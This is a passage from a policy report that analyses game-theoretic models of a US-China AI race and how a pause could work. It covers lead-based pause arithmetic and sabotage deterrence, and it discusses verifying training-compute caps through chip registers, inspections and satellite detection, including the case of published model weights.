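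Knowing more about capabilities can therefore raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, and their capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all precautions. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. This is because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, while a team that doesn't know any capabilities has to choose its precautions for an average case.

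However, full information can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters less. With enmity of 0.5 and half the spread in capability, it gives a 42% chance of disaster, compared with 56% when teams know only their own capabilities. In both examples, disaster is least likely when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, but that is hardly possible when Epoch and others publish scores for every major model.

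This model covers a single race with one finish. It fits OpenAI's August pause poorly, since OpenAI stopped some of its training while Anthropic was close behind. Companies that expect to release many more AI models may care more about avoiding a scandal than avoiding a few weeks' delay.

### Models of the American and Chinese case

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, applies the two games to the United States and China. The first country to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A country that keeps a baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

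For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the two countries can sustain a slower pace only if they think the danger costs each of them more than 1.6. If accelerating improved a country's chances less, so that x was 0.4, a cost above 0.8 would be enough. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), finds that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

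Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries start level, so their model leaves out the American lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a lead. In its model, a leader and a follower each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racing side wins. The table uses the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty. It shows how bad a disaster must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, before each side pauses. The clear leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice.

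| Choice | Countries level | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | Any harm |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

If a disaster is three times as bad as a win is good, two evenly matched countries are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other does, so they could agree to pause. With a clear leader, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to overtake it. A longer American lead could therefore make Washington more willing to slow down and Beijing less willing. This conflicts with Amodei's hope that lengthening the lead with chip controls will make pacing easier, at least for the part of his plan that needs China's cooperation.

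The threshold also depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. For level countries, it would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 if the loser still got 30% of the benefit of a safe win, for example by using the winner's technology. If Kahl and Mitre are right that being first may not prove decisive, the prospects for an agreement are better.

The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The formulas do not by themselves favour either side of the debate over a ban, but in the model each country chooses only once, so neither can pause, watch its rival and change course.

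*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, measured as a share of the fastest possible AI progress. Disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

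Only racing is stable if the rate of disaster when both race is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing is stable if that rate is above (1 − g)α. Between these cutoffs, both are stable, as in a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of full speed (g = 0.9), they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger.

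When pacing works in this model, the leader slows or stops until the follower catches up, and then both advance no faster than safety research. The leader accepts losing its lead because the follower would also lose everything in a disaster, and so has its own reason to slow down once it catches up. But the leader refuses to wait if AI is already too far ahead of safety research. In the American debate, by contrast, even Amodei wants to pace development without letting China catch up.

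Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. The longer a company can work on a model before its rival sees it, the bigger the lead it can build by cheating, although pacing survives a delay of any length if the danger is high enough. Such delays do occur. Mythos Preview, for example, was used internally for six weeks. The finding doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because they model a race without an agreement, in which knowing that a rival is close encourages the leader to cut corners. Under an agreement, each side needs to see the other's progress to keep its own promise.

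### How long the leader could pause alone

The results of these models are not expressed in months, so the following simple calculation is this report's own illustration. Let L be the lead in months, p the length of a one-sided pause in months, and d the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's new releases. During the pause the follower advances by (1 − d)p months, which leaves a lead of L − (1 − d)p. The leader can therefore pause for up to L / (1 − d) months without falling behind.

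| Lead before the pause | d | Lead after a 12-month pause | Longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | −8 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 0.5 | −2 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 0 | −5 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 0.5 | 1 month | 14 months |

A four-month lead is close to Kimi K3's lag at release, and seven months is Epoch's average. The United States could pause for a year without being overtaken only if d were at least 0.67 with a four-month lead, or 0.42 with a seven-month lead. The evidence on distillation doesn't establish whether the true value of d is close to either figure.

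Slowing down uses up less of the lead than stopping for the same length of time. A year at half speed uses up as much as a six-month pause. With a four-month lead and d at 0.5, the United States would still be a month ahead after a year at half speed.

The formula is probably too favorable to the leader, because it assumes that the follower loses the leader's help as soon as the pause begins. If American models already on sale kept helping China as much as before, China would advance at full speed until it caught up and only then slow to half speed. A four-month lead would last four months whatever the value of d, and after a year China would be four months ahead instead of two.

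If both countries pause, the lead simply stays at L.

### What lost customers add to the cost

A country that pauses alone may also lose customers. Abraham and colleagues account for this in a version of their model with many rounds, in which countries earn something from AI in every round that passes without AGI. In this version, the further away AGI seems, the smaller the gain in market share needed to tempt a country to speed up. Suppose the earlier example also includes a danger that causes a loss of 2, each round has an 80% chance of passing without AGI, and each country picks one pace and sticks to it. A slower joint pace is then stable only if a country that accelerated alone would earn less than 0.1 extra in each round without AGI. If the chance is 95%, the limit falls to about 0.02.

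Adoption of the rival's models raises this cost because customers who already use them can switch more easily. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a tenth of American developers' customers reconsider their supplier each month of a pause, and those who already have a Chinese model running switch to it. If 10% of customers have one, the Americans lose about 11% of their customers in a year. If half have one, they lose about 46%. They would also have less revenue to spend on chips afterwards, which could shorten the American lead further.

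These losses would probably be small at first, since existing American models would stay on sale and remain better than Chinese ones. They would grow as Chinese developers caught up. OpenRouter's users might switch within months, but companies that rely on American models for important work may take much longer.

A joint pause would remove most of this disadvantage, because neither side would have a better new model to offer, though Chinese developers could still win customers on price. The use of Chinese models abroad also makes it more tempting for China to break the agreement, since many customers would be ready to use a secretly improved Qwen or DeepSeek model.

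### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that threats might restrain both countries without an agreement. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

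AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal by arguing that states have a strong incentive to make such threats anyway. A country with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that undermine even nuclear deterrence, so its rivals would not wait passively. The article argues that, with the right precautions, governments can turn this impulse into a stable system.

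In the game at the start of this section, the threat of sabotage makes it less attractive for a country to continue alone. At a 5% risk of disaster, continuing alone was worth 5. If successful sabotage would leave the country with −5 instead, the threat deters it only when sabotage is more than 50% likely to succeed. A country that protected its data centres well enough to cut that chance to 30% would still gain 2 by continuing. Each side therefore has a reason to protect its own projects, and to attack before its rival finishes doing the same.

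Critics doubt that a rival could act in time. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the proposal with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium backed by a willingness to bomb rogue data centres. Such enforcement works only if outsiders can recognise dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds an AI smarter than humans. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because a country can retaliate after the other side launches its missiles. A country may have no way to threaten a rival that already has superintelligence.

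*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM does not settle into an equilibrium and that the uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A government that expected sabotage could easily misread an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.

Under MAIM, a short lead might make sabotage less likely, because a follower a few months behind can hope to catch up without it. China would have more reason to attack if the United States were about to pull far ahead, for instance by using AI to automate most AI research. The long lead that many American officials want could therefore be the most dangerous.

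### Numbers that nobody has measured

Whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% figure on surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. These surveys record researchers' opinions, but the games depend on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, since those leaders will make the decision.

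The two governments may disagree about the risk, though most of these models assume they agree. Suppose China puts the risk at 20% and the United States puts it at 5%. Under the payoffs above, the United States continues whatever China does. China would prefer a joint pause, but it expects the United States to continue, so it continues too. One government's low estimate of the risk is therefore enough to keep both racing. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he puts a very high value on winning, which has the same effect as a low estimate of the risk.

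Other conclusions rest on guesses about people's behaviour. Nobody knows what share of customers would leave during a pause, or how often sabotage of a well-defended data centre would succeed. Experiments on distillation could help estimate d, how much Chinese developers depend on American releases, but they wouldn't measure what those developers learn from seeing that an American company has made something work.

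## Checking compliance when model weights are public

The models of racing suggest that a joint pause holds only if each country is confident enough that the other is pausing too. Each could have that confidence without trusting the other. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact would instead rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

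A pacing agreement would need inspectors to check three things: that nobody carries out a training run above the limit, that nobody hides a large group of chips, and that nobody uses existing models to get around the limit. Researchers have fairly detailed plans for checking the first and partial plans for the second, but the third is very hard to check when model weights are public.

### What a limit would measure

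Most proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed draft. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². For models that existed before the agreement, it would ban further training above 10²³ operations. These caps are lower than a more modest agreement might need, because the draft is meant to prevent superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took three times the 10²⁴ limit.

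Other proposals set the cap up to a thousand times higher, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. The choice affects how easily someone could cheat. The times here assume that each Nvidia H100 chip achieves 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second:

| Cap on a training run | Proposals that use it | Time to reach it on 10,000 hidden H100s | Time on 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
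| 10²⁴ | 1 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 2 | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A high cap is much easier to enforce, but it lets developers build more capable models. It also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on training methods. Those restrictions would be harder to enforce than limits on chips and would face more resistance from scientists.

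There is also disagreement about whether a cap should count only the original training or include later training and use, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes. This matters a great deal for open-weight models.

### From a chip register to a checked training run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

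Combining their methods with Scher and colleagues' draft gives roughly this procedure:

1. Each country registers its data centres within 120 days. The register gives the location, type and number of chips in every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, with serial numbers where available. The country updates it every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving chips.
2. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and compare them with manufacturers' and sellers' records. They follow new chips from the factory to a registered site.
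3. Before a large training run, the developer submits its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
4. During the run, the chips or attached devices keep a log, and the developer saves copies of the partly trained model.
5. Inspectors repeat parts of the run on computers they trust and check that they get the same results. They also compare the declared work with the site's power use.
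6. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites. If they find a suspicious building, their government can request an inspection at short notice.

The power comparison in step 5 checks whether the declared jobs account for all the computing a data centre did. Suppose a data centre's electricity use suggests that its chips performed 10²⁵ operations in a month, but the declared jobs account for only 6 × 10²⁴. The operator would have to explain the other 40%. Without this check, a developer could submit an accurate log of one training run and leave out another.

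Inspectors could also limit what chips can do. Training usually requires much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train large models. Slow cables would be less effective against reinforcement learning, because generating the model's attempts is much like answering users' questions.

### What is ready, and what needs years

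| Method | What it checks | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Available now, but how well they would work is unclear |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Available now |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Chips and activity at declared sites | Possible now, but intrusive |
| Network recorders and power sensors | Whether the declared work is the real work | Needs development, perhaps a few years |
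| Security features in chips | What each chip has been doing | Two to five years for strong versions, plus time to install them |

Scher and colleagues take the range of two to five years from a 2024 estimate, which they kept because they saw little progress in the following year. They think adapting existing chips would take another one to two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained among the mechanisms that do not meet the standard a treaty would need.

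*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network recorder, a device that captures a cluster's traffic so that both sides can check it later. The design is only schematic, and it would not help find undeclared chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), concludes that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install special hardware in data centres and build a jointly checked facility that could analyse secret data without revealing it. Scher and colleagues think the agreement they propose would be technically sufficient if countries implemented it immediately. The two groups differ mainly in how much intrusion they assume governments will accept. Scher and colleagues would put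 inspectors beside the chips from the start and switch off any hardware they could not verify. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for work they want to keep secret.

Harack and colleagues' assumption seems closer to how Washington and Beijing behave. An American company is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors near its unreleased models, and Beijing already suspects American AI software of containing backdoors. Domestic rules don't provide the necessary access either. Under China's latest safety framework, developers should check safety during training, but the framework is only guidance. Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express that the binding powers to inspect training data apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. A laboratory training a model for its own use might therefore fall outside them.

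Five years is much longer than the measured gap between the countries, which is a matter of months, so there is reason to start work on verification early even without wanting a pause now. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they still want the United States to speed up work on verification. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. But experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* say the current talks might produce incident notification and are not expected to cover comprehensive governance.

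### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. Its computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but cooling towers would look out of place there on a satellite image. In one test, a program that classified such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed four smaller ones.

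Smaller sites are much harder to find. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Power records are ambiguous because factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw electricity steadily day and night.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined government might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding a site at the upper end would be difficult. Their 10-megawatt threshold is also based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

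Ownership records narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to particular companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and 3.4 million to other small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips, though buying that many in secret and assembling them into clusters would be a large operation.

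A big training run involves many engineers, technicians and suppliers, so whistleblowers could report sites that satellites miss. They would probably be less help in China, where many laboratories have no policy to protect them. An agreement could offer whistleblowers protection and rewards abroad, but their families might remain at home.

### Chinese chips and rented clusters

Tracking new chips is feasible largely because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. But Huawei and SMIC are building a separate supply chain, whose records are in China. American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as data centres, or they could only estimate how many chips China had made.

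China's separate chip industry also complicates monitoring inside the chips. Washington would not rely on logs from Huawei processors, and Beijing would have similar doubts about Nvidia's. External recorders that both sides had designed and inspected would avoid some of this problem, which is a good reason to develop them even if on-chip methods eventually prove more precise. Smuggled chips are another problem because they appear in neither official Chinese records nor the exporter's customer list.

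If each country listed only the chips on its own soil, both registers would miss chips rented in third countries. Data centre owners abroad would therefore have to identify their customers. The US rule on remote access is a start, but its threshold is 47 times the size of the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft would leave unmonitored. A rented cluster just below the US threshold could exceed the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days.

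A developer could also spread training over several small sites. Under Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions, one cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and eight such clusters working together perfectly would take three months. The 128 chips would cost only about $4 million at 2025 prices. Slow connections between sites make this less efficient today, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will solve the problem. Scher and colleagues would ban research into distributed training methods. If distributed training becomes easy, inspectors will have to control small clusters as well as large ones.

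### What published weights change

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using weights already published, but think inspectors could prevent large modifications to them. Whether inspectors could prevent a particular modification depends on how much compute it needs, as DeepSeek-V3 illustrates.

V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Its original training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek later turned V3's base model into the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours of chip time for V3 and 147,000 for the work on R1, which suggests that the conversion took about 5% as much compute. Scher and colleagues' rounded figure for R1, which includes the original training, would allow for up to about a third. The last column uses their estimate of what 16 H100s can do:

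| Task | Operations | Share of original training | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train V3 from scratch | 3 × 10²⁴ | 100% | 6 years |
| Turn V3 into R1 | 1.6 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 5–33% | 4 months to 2 years |
| Reach the draft's cap on later training | 10²³ | 3% | 73 days |
| Train V3 on another 20 billion tokens | 4.4 × 10²¹ | 0.15% | 3 days |

Converting V3 to R1 would have broken the draft's cap, so Scher and colleagues are right that a cap can cover the largest modifications. But someone could train V3 on 20 billion more tokens, about as many as in one of Olmo 3's main training sets, without even reaching the level at which the draft requires approval. This could teach V3 a specialised skill or undo its training to refuse harmful requests, though it would be unlikely to produce a new frontier model.

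The draft also has a gap between its two main limits. A cluster small enough to avoid registration would take two years to exceed the cap on new models, but could exceed the cap on modifying existing ones in under 11 weeks.

Memory makes this somewhat harder than the times suggest. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. V3's weights take up about half of that, but training all its parameters would require storing several more numbers for each one, and those would not fit. A small cluster would probably have to train an adapter instead. Kimi K3, one of the largest Chinese models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would need 1,400 gigabytes, so the model would not fit on 16 H100s without heavier compression or much slower methods. Limits on small clusters could therefore restrict the use of the biggest open models, but developers have also published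 many capable smaller ones.

Running a model for longer can also improve its results by letting it reason at greater length or make several attempts. Writing a million tokens with V3 takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, so a user could do this 40 million times before using as much compute as the original training. A cap on training compute alone would not count any of this use. Scher and colleagues were not very worried about this in 2025, when existing models did not seem capable enough to do much AI research. Their view is less reassuring now that Amodei says AI is already helping to build its successors.

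Removing model weights from Hugging Face would not help much, because users can share them privately. V3's weights, for example, fit on a single ordinary hard drive. Developers also publish new versions of open models too quickly for inspectors to test each one thoroughly, and companies make many more modified versions that they do not publish.

Published weights would matter most if a pacing agreement succeeded. At present, old open models matter less as better ones replace them. An effective cap would keep them close to the frontier while people kept finding better ways to adapt them. Developers might also rush to publish weights before the agreement took effect, so negotiators would need to settle the release rules early.

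### Why a cap could still be worth having

Building a much better base model in secret would still take a great deal of compute. A government that wanted to reach 10²⁷ operations in less than a year would need almost 100,000 H100s or the equivalent. It would have to obtain, power and cool the chips, and keep everyone involved quiet. Adapting old weights would give it a better starting point, but the result would probably not be a substitute for a new frontier model.

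An agreement could also control future releases without recalling old ones. The two governments could require developers to test any model above a certain size and get approval before publishing its weights. This would fit Beijing's move towards security reviews better than a ban on open weights would. The rule would not slow training, but it would prevent developers from publishing the weights of new models that proved dangerous.

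Arms control has also worked with imperfect monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one to inform a future system for AI.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent for two rivals checking each other. The United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Satellites could photograph missile bases, but not the inside of a closed container leaving a factory. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage.

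The treaty therefore let American inspectors keep watch outside the plant for up to 13 years. They could weigh any vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the plant. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a factory in Utah. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible.

It is similarly hard to tell from outside what a data centre is being used for. Inspectors at the fence could measure power, heat and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues think reliable checks would also require people or devices inside. AI inspections would therefore be more intrusive than the monitoring at Votkinsk.

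The INF Treaty also shows the limits of such checks. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The treaty had still removed a whole class of missiles for many years. But a few secret missiles would not have quickly changed the balance between two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons, so Washington had time to argue about the evidence for years. A successful breach of an AI agreement might erase a lead of several months before the inspectors had finished their report.

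How much cheating an agreement could tolerate depends on its purpose. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so they cannot accept even one successful breach. An agreement meant only to slow AI development in both countries could still work despite some small violations, as long as neither side gained much from them.

Negotiators could also limit the agreement to what inspectors can detect. The test ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. A first AI agreement could set a high cap on new training runs and exempt small modifications of published models. Governments would have to deal with misuse of those models in other ways.
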